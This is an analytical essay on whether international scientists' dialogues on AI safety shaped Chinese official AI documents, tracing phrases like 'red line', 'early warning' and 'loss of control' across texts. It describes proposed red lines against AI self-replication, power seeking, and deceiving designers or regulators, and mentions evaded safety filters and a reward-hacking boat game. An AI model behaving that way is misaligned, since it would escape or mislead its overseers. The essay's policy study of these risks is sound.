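# Did scientists' dialogues on AI safety shape China's official AI safety documents?

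## The dialogues, the documents and three explanations

Since 2023, some of China's best-known computer scientists and a few former officials have signed joint statements with Western colleagues about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They warn that people could lose control of AI systems, and ask governments to set red lines that no system may cross and to arrange early warning when a system approaches one. In the same years, the Chinese Communist Party, government ministries and the committees that write China's technical standards have issued their own texts on AI. Some of these contain very similar wording and others contain none of it. In a few cases, the wording appeared in the official text first.

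It is still unclear whether the scientists' meetings shaped the official texts. One of the Chinese founders says they did, while at least one observer of Chinese regulation doubts that academic debate affects policy much. To test the claim, one has to compare the dates, wording and authorship of each text. A reader therefore needs to know who met, what they signed, and how much weight each Chinese document carries.

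### Two unofficial dialogues

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts and former officials from different countries on a matter that governments also negotiate. The usual model is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among others, and presents today's AI dialogues as a similar effort. The Berggruen Institute, which owns Noema, has helped host or pay for both dialogues described below, so this favorable comparison comes from an interested party.

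Track II meetings are designed to achieve only modest results. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one such dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants explore "not policies, but ideas", and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Officials can take up some of the ideas or walk away. Edelman argued that the format is useful because people in government have no time for hundred-hour discussions and rely on outsiders to do the thinking. But deniability makes influence harder to trace, because a government that borrows an idea from a Track II meeting has no reason to say so.

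The older of the two dialogues, on AI in military and national security systems, began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, founded it. According to *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), the first round took place in Beijing, the second in Munich in February 2020 and the third online that October. There had been eleven rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025).

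Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written by Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl in April 2024, lists what the teams had agreed by then: that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and stay under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, which closely matches the teams' earlier position. But the two governments could easily have reached that position without a think tank. The teams also worked quietly and, apart from a glossary of AI terms, have published little that can be compared with official texts.

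By contrast, each of the five meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) so far has ended with a signed statement in English and Chinese, so there is a dated public text to compare with the official documents. Four people founded the series: the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies' labs, organises it.

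| Meeting | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023; statement published 31 October | Registration, audits, red lines, shutdown |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Five named red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good; emergency preparedness |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Deception by AI systems |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

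In Beijing and again in Shanghai, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials after their own discussions. This is the most direct contact between the dialogues and the Chinese state on public record. It is some evidence of influence, but it establishes only that officials heard the proposals.

The agenda had moved a long way by the London meeting. The meeting's statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in both languages, is mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The signatories expected such people to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release. They said the United States and China bear particular responsibility. Loss of control appears near the end, as one of the dangers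 still ahead, and the English summary in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) gives it the same place.

### The Chinese participants

Four Chinese names recur, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao is the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He spent thirty years at American universities before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

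Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, is a scholar of technology policy and an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 he chaired the expert committee that wrote a set of ethical norms on AI for the Ministry of Science and Technology. Fu Ying was involved in both dialogues. She helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. According to a biographical note, she was ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines and chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of China's legislature.

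Yao and Zhang signed the first statement, at Ditchley. Xue and Fu, who are closer to government and so were best placed to get a phrase into an official document, did not join until the Beijing meeting in March 2024.

Professors like these matter more in policymaking in China than in the United States. Sheehan explains that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while company executives keep a lower profile than in the United States, where they dominate the debate. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Yao, Xue and Fu as "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their standing at home and abroad to push an issue onto the agenda. But the same standing makes them ambiguous evidence, because a man who chaired a ministry's committee in 2021 and signed an international statement in 2024 could have carried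 ideas in either direction.

### The Ditchley statement

Nineteen people signed the first IDAIS statement, which came out just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints it in English and Chinese. The statement's main claim is that only coordinated global action on safety research and governance can keep "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from putting humanity at unacceptable risk. Frontier AI means the most advanced systems of the day.

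The signatories begin with the principles that AI safety is a global public good, that it deserves public and private funding, and that everyone should share in its advances. They add that governments, above all those of the leading AI nations, must prevent the worst outcomes from malicious or careless actors and restrain reckless competition, and that the international community should create a process for coordinating on advanced AI.

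The signatories then warn that users can easily get round developers' safety filters. Current systems produce convincing misinformation and might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. Future systems "may escape human control altogether". Even systems that do what their designers want could destabilise existing institutions. For these reasons, the signatories believe AI may pose an existential risk within decades.

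Under the recommendations for domestic law, anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold should have to register it, even if it is an open-source copy or derivative. Governments should monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They should also require frontier developers to undergo independent audits of their information security and their models' safety, and to share with the authorities their risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of how their systems will behave.

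The signatories already recommend "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy of it, through fast and safe procedures that governments should work together to maintain. They say developers of the most advanced models should show regulators, during training and again before release, that the system will not cross the lines. The signatories did not say where the lines lie, which was set out five months later in Beijing.

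The statement ends by discussing research. It says that advanced systems must demonstrably follow their designers' intent and appropriate norms and values, withstand attackers and rare failures, and remain under sufficient human control. To achieve this, it calls for a global network of safety institutions. It also calls for leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and for governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

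A Chinese drafter would presumably have worked from the Chinese version of the Ditchley statement. It uses *hongxian* (红线), red line, but not *yujing* (预警), early warning, or *shikong* (失控), the compact term for loss of control that later became common. Instead of *shikong*, the signatories wrote of systems that might "completely break away from human control" (完全脱离人类的控制). An official who wrote *shikong* or *yujing* in 2024 could have taken the idea from the statement, but would have had to find the term elsewhere. The Chinese is also firmer than the English in two places. It uses "will" (将) where the English has AI that "may pose" an existential risk, and it requires that developers "must" (必须) prove their case to obtain approval, where in the English they "should" satisfy the regulators.

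### How Chinese official texts rank

Chinese official documents on AI differ greatly in authority, so the same phrase may matter far more in one than in another. Decisions of the Party's leading bodies carry the most authority. The most important of these for AI is the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024, which called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Ng's *AI Policy in China* places plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks.

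A leader's speech comes next. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012) notes that Chinese officials treat one leader's statement as less authoritative than a committee-approved document. Nine men shared the top leadership in 2012, but Xi has since gathered much more power, so the gap is probably narrower now. A speech's authority also depends on the occasion. One given inside the Politburo, the Party's ruling body of about two dozen people, counts for more than a greeting to a conference. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that on 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first meeting devoted to AI since 2018.

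Regulations rank lower politically but can bind companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, has led most of the work on them. Under rules from July 2023, developers must register public chatbots and image generators with the government. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), an annual review by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

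Guidance from standards committees ranks below that. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, China's most influential AI standards body. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding. Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered version 3.0 in September 2026.

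Conference documents come last. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) records that Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks. A premier's presence gives such a document weight, but the document creates no duties for Chinese companies.

The more authoritative documents tend to be less detailed. The plenum gave AI safety a single clause, while TC260 lists risks and countermeasures at length. The documents with the most room for ideas from a scientists' statement are therefore among those that commit the leadership to the least.

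The other explanation is copying. Lower-level officials follow their superiors' lead. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes that TC260 wrote Framework 1.0 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles from October 2023. Some expressions are *tifa*, fixed political phrases that Party media must repeat word for word. RAND, the American research institute, stresses that a *tifa* needs a clear line of authority back to the leaders and that nobody may rephrase it. So when the same phrase about human control appears in five Chinese documents, officials may have chosen it once and copied it into the other four.

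### Anquan and other shared words

The most common word in these texts, *anquan* (安全), is also the hardest to interpret. It means both "safety" and "security", and readers can tell which only from context. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a news item on Framework 1.0, uses "AI safety governance framework" in its headline and "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" in its first sentence. Translations of the Party's own documents also vary. Concordia AI observes that the official English version of the plenum decision uses "safety" where translations of some earlier documents used "security".

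The difference matters because *anquan* evaluations can cover very different risks. The CAC's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to complete one, which Sheehan says was meant to prevent politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic or social rights. Someone reading the rules in translation could mistake this for the kind of safety audit that the Ditchley signatories wanted. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Senior leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which Sheehan reads as referring more to national security and sovereign control over the technology than to a machine that might escape its operators.

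The plenum put AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and covered AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though not necessarily the runaway AI systems that worry the scientists.

Two more terms have different meanings in the dialogues and in Chinese official language. In the dialogues, a red line is a specific thing an AI system must never do, while Chinese officials use the term for any limit that must not be crossed, including quite ordinary ones. The scientists use "early warning" to mean a measured level of capability that shows a red line is near. For Chinese emergency planners, it is the alert they issue before a flood or an epidemic, and the plenum decision uses the term in that sense in a line on biosecurity.

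### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the words came from the dialogues. In the announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin is quoted as saying that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is also a founder of the series, and he named no document. Singer and colleagues argue more cautiously that ideas about AI safety from abroad can spread into a different political system without a treaty if well-connected people adapt them to local conditions. They thought a speech by Xi suggested that this circle "may be influencing" the leadership.

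The domestic explanation is that Chinese agencies would have written much the same texts without the dialogues. Concern about catastrophic AI risk was already circulating among Chinese experts in the late 2010s. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper arguing that a self-improving general AI would by default end in catastrophe. He has also lectured the Politburo on AI, so he did not need IDAIS to reach the leadership. Agencies also have institutional reasons to keep issuing documents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that academic arguments over AI governance seem to have limited influence on policy, and that the CAC, which has been in no hurry to pass new binding rules, stays involved through TC260's yearly updates.

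The signalling explanation is that Chinese officials have long feared exclusion from the bodies that write international rules, and talking about AI safety is one way to secure a seat. Sheehan notes that the Bletchley summit declaration, which China signed, imposed no new requirements, and that Beijing had plenty of reasons besides AI safety to attend. Singer and colleagues similarly think the government backed the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly to take part in global discussions. They found few signs that it would test Chinese models at home. The plenum decision fits this explanation badly because it was a blueprint for domestic policy, and its clause on AI safety comes straight after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, in a passage on public safety.

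Each account leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | After a joint statement, with time for drafting | Unusual terms or lists from the statement | Chinese regulators and developers as well as foreigners |
| Domestic | On the agencies' own calendar | Continues earlier Chinese rules and Party phrases | Chinese agencies and companies |
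| Signalling | Around summits, state visits and conferences | General, close to what other governments already accept | Foreign governments; the words are rare in binding rules at home |

The Venice statement did not shape Framework 1.0, which TC260 published on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting closed. Drafting and clearing a national framework takes more than a day. TC260 has published a new version every September, and that schedule is enough to explain the timing.

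The explanations are compatible with one another. A diplomat might pick a phrase from an IDAIS statement because it will be well received abroad, in which case the wording came from the dialogue and the motive from foreign policy. Influence can also run towards the dialogues. The English version of the Ditchley statement describes AI safety as a "global public good", but the Chinese version has only "common interest" (共同利益). In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a report on AI safety as a global public good, with Xue Lan as lead drafter. Two months later the scientists in Venice, including Xue, made the literal Chinese for "global public good" (全球公共产品) central to their statement.

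### Four checks for a trace

A similar phrase proves little by itself, so the cases that follow are judged by four tests. The dialogue text must have been published before the official document, with some allowance for what participants may have passed on earlier. The wording must be distinctive. There should be a known route from the people who signed the dialogue text to the people who drafted the official document. No earlier Chinese text should contain the same thing.

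A ministry's guidance can resemble an earlier dialogue statement because both drew on an older rule. Suppose that a dialogue statement in May recommends that developers seal a model for 72 hours after a serious accident, and that a Chinese ministry issues guidance in October with the same 72-hour seal. The statement came first, the number is unusual, and one of the signatories advised the drafting group, so the ministry appears to have borrowed from the dialogue. But suppose that a 2019 rule for chemical plants also orders operators to seal their equipment for 72 hours after an accident. The ministry may have taken the idea from that rule, and the adviser may even have brought it from there to the dialogue.

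Distinctive wording is rarer than it may seem. In 2024 Hass and Kahl, writing about the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, listed hospitals, dams, water treatment, electrical grids and air traffic control as examples of vulnerable infrastructure. The IDAIS signatories in London listed hospitals, water supply, the grid, financial markets and air traffic control. These are stock examples, so neither group need have copied the other. Even the demand made at Ditchley for a third of research budgets to go to safety was not new. In a recent paper, Yao and Xue, with Bengio and others, had asked the big technology companies for the same share. A Chinese official who repeated the figure could have taken it from either source.

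The checks can also miss real influence, because people change the wording when they speak to audiences at home. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that Xue spoke of "bottom lines" on safety in an interview with a Chinese magazine eight days after the Beijing meeting, where he had signed a statement on red lines. Zhang Hongjiang, a founder of the Beijing Academy of AI who had signed the demand for a third of research spending, asked a Chinese audience that month for 10 or 15 percent. If the signatories do not repeat their statement exactly, a ministry that took the idea from them is unlikely to either.

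Evidence that the dialogues reached the drafters is usually the weakest part of the case for influence. Advisers' names sometimes become public, but drafts and internal comments almost never do, and a meeting with unnamed "senior officials" may or may not have reached the people who wrote the documents.

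## What Chinese official texts said about control of AI before the dialogues

Chinese agencies had been writing about the control of AI for six years when the first IDAIS meeting opened in October 2023. The meeting can't have influenced these earlier texts, so they are the baseline for every later case. But it is easy to read too much into them, because the agencies used several of the same words as the scientists about other concerns, such as leaks of state secrets.

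### Early warning in the 2017 plan

Chinese AI policy largely starts from the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan), dated 8 July 2017 and published on 20 July. The plan is mostly about growth and sets a target of a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030. One of its research goals is a hybrid of human and machine intelligence whose learning and thinking would match or exceed the human level. The plan presents this as research to fund and includes no warning about it.

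In a short subsection on safety towards the end, the State Council called for an AI *anquan* "monitoring and early-warning mechanism" (监测预警机制), along with test platforms, certification, and supervision at every stage from the design of an algorithm to its use. The State Council was therefore already using *yujing* ("early warning") for AI in 2017, six years before the Ditchley statement.

But the mechanism comes at the end of a sentence about national security and state secrets, so "security" is the better translation of *anquan* here. The drafters named no level of capability that would set off a warning. For the wider risks, they told officials to watch employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. *Yujing* occurs nine times in the plan, and in the other eight cases AI is the tool used to warn of something else, such as financial trouble, unsafe food or earthquakes.

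In a passage on global governance, the State Council proposed research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化) as a problem common to all countries, a phrase that comes closer to what the scientists later feared. *Yihua* is the standard Chinese translation of Marx's "alienation", in which the things people make come to dominate them, so anyone trained in Party theory already knew a word that could describe machines turning on their makers. The State Council did not explain the phrase, and it does not appear in the ethical norms of 2021 or the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

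### Two meanings of "controllable"

The plan also contains the word *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), which has two meanings. One is that the state controls a technology, so Chinese authorities can decide who supplies it, where people use it and what it does to society, and no foreign government can cut it off. The other is that people control a system's behaviour, so the machine does what its operators intend and stops when they tell it to.

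A country can have either kind of control without the other. If a company in Shenzhen trains a model on Chinese chips, under Chinese licences, and the model starts to ignore instructions to shut down, the state still has sovereign control over the technology, but the engineers have lost control of the system. If a hospital in Chengdu rents an American model that always shuts down on command, the staff can control the system, but China lacks sovereign control because the US government can also shut the model down.

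In the 2017 plan, control mostly means control by the state. The plan calls for China to lead in theory, hold the "commanding heights" in technology and be "secure and controllable" (安全可控) in applications, all goals of national strength. It also calls for "secure, reliable and controllable" development, straight after listing AI's possible effects on jobs, law, privacy and international relations. That passage concerns how the government would manage the effects of the technology as a whole, and does not address whether an operator can stop a particular machine.

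### The white papers of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a white paper on AI standards. In a passage quoted by Concordia AI, the white paper demands that the authorities regulate and assess AI systems that directly affect "the safety of humanity" and may threaten people. This description is broad enough to cover both a superintelligence beyond human control and a self-driving lorry.

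TC 260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* is far more detailed. Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and IBM's Chinese arm were among the institutions that wrote it. The preface cites Xi's instruction, given at a Politburo study session, to keep AI secure, reliable and under control. Xi tied this to the people's interests and national security, which supports Sheehan's view that leaders used the formula mainly in its sovereign sense.

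Concordia AI reported in 2023 that this white paper warns of algorithmic "self-improvement". But the passage does not describe a system that redesigns itself to become more capable, so it is poor evidence of early official concern about one. It discusses black boxes, meaning systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The white paper says that neural networks show "emergence" (涌现性), meaning complex behaviour that arises from simple rules, and "autonomy". In what it calls today's weak AI, autonomy means that an algorithm can learn and evolve from unlabelled data without a programmer intervening. The stated problem is that people cannot explain the results.

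The section on infrastructure, a few pages later, contains better evidence. It notes two problems of control in the behavioural sense: complex systems can enter more states than anyone can test, and the behaviour of a system that keeps learning after release may be hard to predict.

TC 260, however, treated controllability as a matter of information security. It wrote that AI security "is still a part of cybersecurity", and controllability was already on the traditional list of cybersecurity attributes, along with confidentiality, integrity and availability. TC 260 defined it as the ability to control AI assets so as to prevent deliberate or accidental abuse. This definition addresses misuse by people, whereas the Ditchley signatories also feared the system itself.

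### A "loss of control" risk in January 2021?

On 5 January 2021 TC260 issued a guideline on preventing ethical security risks in AI, for people who research, build and deploy it. The guideline may contain the first official use of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists four dangers behind it: harm to social values, infringement of individual rights, unfairness and blurred responsibility. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a set of slides from the China Center for Information Industry Development, an institute under the industry ministry, lists five ethical risks. Four match SESEC's, and the fifth is "loss-of-control risk" (失控性风险).

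The five-part list very probably goes back to the guideline and already included loss of control there, but slides from 2025 cannot prove what TC260 wrote in 2021. There is also some evidence that the term never caught on. Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs the talks with Brookings, has compiled a glossary of AI risk terms. Its *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025) states that Chinese literature has no definition of loss of control for AI, and builds one from the ordinary meaning of "control". If TC260 had defined the term four years earlier, specialists in the field had either missed the definition or thought it did not count.

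It is clearer that the guideline dealt with human intervention. The law firm Freshfields notes in *China standardises AI ethics* that TC260 recommended failsafe mechanisms, including ways for people to step in manually. The firm also found little new in the general principles. The concerns closely matched those in earlier frameworks from Singapore, Hong Kong and the European Union, and TC260 cited the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019.

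### "Always under human control"

The phrase that matters most for the later cases dates from 25 September 2021, when the expert committee chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms for AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology put all 25 articles online the next day in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). The fourth of six basic requirements in Article 3 is to "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). Under it, people keep full power to make their own decisions. They may refuse an AI service, and may leave an interaction or halt an AI system at any time, so that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

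This is plainly control over a system's behaviour. Sheehan calls it the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering Chinese policy, but notes that it was soft law from a single ministry. Even "hint" may be too strong. The ministry's introduction listed privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness as the public concerns the committee had considered. The first rights in the control clause belong to a customer who would rather deal with a human being. But the right to halt a system is not limited to that situation, and neither is the word "always".

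Other articles address topics that the IDAIS scientists later took up. Under Article 8, managers should monitor and assess risks and set up an effective "risk early-warning mechanism" (风险预警机制). Under Article 17, suppliers should prepare emergency plans and be ready to help the responsible parties intervene in a system. The committee set no thresholds or penalties for these measures.

Xue first signed an IDAIS statement two and a half years later, so he had at least as much to contribute to the meetings as to learn from them about human control and the right to switch systems off.

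### The Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the first day of the Ditchley meeting, which ran until 20 October. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), stamped 13:52 that day (06:52 in England), the spokesperson says that Xi had launched it "this morning" at the opening of the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing.

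The spokesperson gave only a summary, which left out the phrase about human control. The full text was public by the next day, when a university website copied 网信中国's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), a post from the CAC's WeChat account. The foreign ministry posted the text on its site on 20 October. The Ditchley signatories published their statement on 31 October, at least twelve days after the full Chinese text became public.

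The scientists might have exchanged drafts before they met, and a hint could have reached Beijing that way. The wording makes this unnecessary. The Foreign Ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023) shares at least four pieces of text with the norms of 2021:

| Wording in the Initiative | Translation | Where it stands in the 2021 norms |
|---|---|---|
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | Article 3, identical |
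| 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 | auditable, supervisable, traceable, trustworthy | Article 12, same order, with "verifiable" and "predictable" as well |
| 具有广泛共识的……治理框架和标准规范 | governance frameworks, norms and standards based on broad consensus | Article 9, identical |
| 窃取、篡改、泄露 | theft, tampering and disclosure (of personal information) | Article 3, identical |

The four shared phrases, including a string of adjectives in the same order, mean that someone drafted the Initiative with the 2021 norms, or a text derived from them, at hand. The domestic explanation is strongest here because each step of the copying is visible. The committee wrote in its preamble that the norms implement the 2017 plan and refine eight governance principles from 2019, which already included "secure and controllable". Officials usually copy phrases from those above them, but here a phrase passed from an expert committee up to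 the head of state.

The clause changed slightly when it was carried into the higher-level Initiative. The 2021 version listed rights for people who use AI. The Initiative drops those rights but keeps the closing words, in a paragraph on testing systems by level of risk that makes those who research and develop AI responsible. This is closer to what the scientists wanted, although it is not binding.

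The Global AI Governance Initiative also lists controllability (可控性) with safety, reliability and fairness as a quality of the technology, and deals with sovereignty in separate clauses. Those clauses require suppliers to respect the laws of the countries they sell to, and oppose using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion abroad or cut other countries off from the supply chain. They are aimed at foreign governments, as is the demand for a stronger voice for developing countries. Diplomacy therefore explains well why Beijing issued the text two weeks before the Bletchley summit, but the wording on control came from a ministry's existing documents.

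### Was the early concern imported?

A Chinese text that predates IDAIS can still draw on Western ideas. The best example is Gao Wen's 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities. According to Sheehan, Gao and his colleagues warned of catastrophe because such a system could repeatedly improve its own design, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human ability far behind. The British mathematician I. J. Good had already described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Sheehan notes that AI researchers around the world had cited and disputed similar claims for years.

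The borrowing is even easier to follow in *人工智能风险研究* by Wang Yanyu (2020), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It builds on the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had all written about machines that outgrow human control. Wang made "AI loss of control" (AI失控) a separate category, in which a system that learns without effective supervision departs from its original goal. The examples include an industrial robot that killed a technician in Germany and an OpenAI program that scored more in a boat-racing game by going round in circles. Wang also wanted "red lines" (红线) for research, with early warning and penalties for dangerous work.

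So all three of the dialogues' key terms appeared together in a Chinese journal three years before Ditchley. Their meanings were not quite the same, since Wang's red lines limit what scientists may study, while IDAIS's limit what an AI system may do. The article also drew on Chinese as well as foreign ideas. Wang credits the idea of "ruin-causing knowledge" (致毁知识) to a Chinese scholar, Liu Yidong, who proposed it in 1999. In 2002, Liu applied *shikong* to the growth of scientific knowledge in general.

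Western ideas also reached official texts through public sources. The 2019 white paper summarises the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017, and lists "human control" among them. It also warns of weapons called "killer bees" (杀人蜂) that pick out their victims by facial recognition. In November 2017 Stuart Russell, later a founder of IDAIS, had shown a United Nations meeting in Geneva a film of tiny drones that kill students this way, and Wang compares the drones to the robot killer bees in a British television series. TC260's drafters had very likely seen the film or read about it. If so, Russell's film influenced a Chinese standards document four years before IDAIS existed.

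The reply is right that many of the ideas came from abroad, but that gives little support to the dialogue explanation. Chinese drafters could get these ideas from foreign principles and films without hearing them from someone who had attended a closed meeting. The boldest foreign idea, that machines might improve themselves, also didn't reach the official texts. Gao had lectured the Politburo, yet the norms published in the same year as his paper contain nothing about it. By July 2024 Gao himself was describing AGI as a distant possibility.

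### What was official by October 2023

Chinese official texts had used the term "early warning" since 2017, and the 2021 norms repeated it. In both texts it meant that someone should watch for problems and report them. No official text had tied early warning to a measured AI capability, so a later one is possible evidence of the dialogues' influence only if it does so.

Loss of control (*shikong*) is the least certain of the three. The term was probably on TC260's list of ethical risks from January 2021, but none of the more senior documents use it. They say instead that AI should stay under human control. Xi had endorsed that wording before the scientists at Ditchley agreed on anything, so its later use in Chinese speeches and plans is not evidence that the scientists had influence. A later warning that AI might escape human control would be stronger evidence, especially if it came from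 the Party leadership rather than TC260, which had probably listed the risk already.

The 2017 plan, the 2021 norms and the Initiative do not contain the term "red line" (*hongxian*), although officials had long used it in other fields, for instance for the minimum area of farmland the country must keep. The closest term in the norms is "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Party expression for preparing for the worst. The norms prohibit some things, such as using AI to endanger national security or public safety, but those bans apply to people. An official list of things that an AI system itself must never do would have been new in October 2023.

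## The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024

Framework 1.0, which TC260 published on 9 September 2024, is closer in wording to an IDAIS statement than any earlier Chinese official document. It warns that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Six months earlier, at their meeting in Beijing, the scientists had made self-copying and power seeking two of their five red lines. Weapons and cyberattacks, which the framework also covers, were two more. These similarities are the strongest evidence that the dialogues shaped China's official documents. But TC260 had already written about self-copying AI before the Beijing meeting, and the framework's description of weapons and cyberattacks follows an American executive order almost phrase by phrase.

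### The two lists side by side

The second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as local partner. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed red lines as a way for governments to coordinate, and said they would add more at later meetings. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, on the "remarkable agreement" in the room, which, if he is right, means the Chinese scientists did not need much persuading.

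Framework 1.0 is much broader. TC260's own English translation, *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), lists 26 risks. Half come from the technology itself, such as poisoned training data or stolen model parameters, and half come from its use. A closing table matches each risk with countermeasures.

| Red line from Beijing | Closest passage in Framework 1.0 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement: no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | AI "conducting self-replication" (item 3.2.4(c)) | TC260 does not mention self-improvement |
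| Power seeking: no AI should act to increase its power and influence unduly | AI "seeking for external power" and trying to seize control from humans (3.2.4(c)) | TC260 adds self-awareness and the acquisition of "external resources" |
| Weapons: no AI should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | AI helps non-experts to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles (3.2.2(c)) | TC260 adds missiles |
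| Cyberattacks: no AI should be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own | People use AI to design cyber weapons and automate attacks (3.2.2(c) and 3.2.1(d)) | In TC260's version the attacker is a person |
| Deception: no AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | None | TC260 mentions only users who cannot tell whether they are dealing with AI |

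Three of the scientists' red lines, on replication, cyberattacks and deception, concern what a system is able to do. A model could therefore cross one before it had harmed anybody, and only a test would show it. The scientists presumably gave deception its own line because a system that could fool its testers would make the other limits unenforceable.

The scientists also proposed that developers be required to show "convincingly" that a system will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous experiments or mathematical proofs. Countries would adopt matching rules, and access to global markets would depend on those rules passing an international audit.

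### What TC260 asked for

TC260 proposed nothing of this kind for runaway AI. The item on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" is the last of the 26 and is one sentence long. The committee listed it under ethical risks, after discrimination and the effects of AI on traditional views of employment, fertility and education. The scientists had described a danger for people alive today and wanted tests ready before it arrived. TC260 did not say when AI might become uncontrollable. It recommended regular safety testing, but no test of whether a model can copy itself or gather power.

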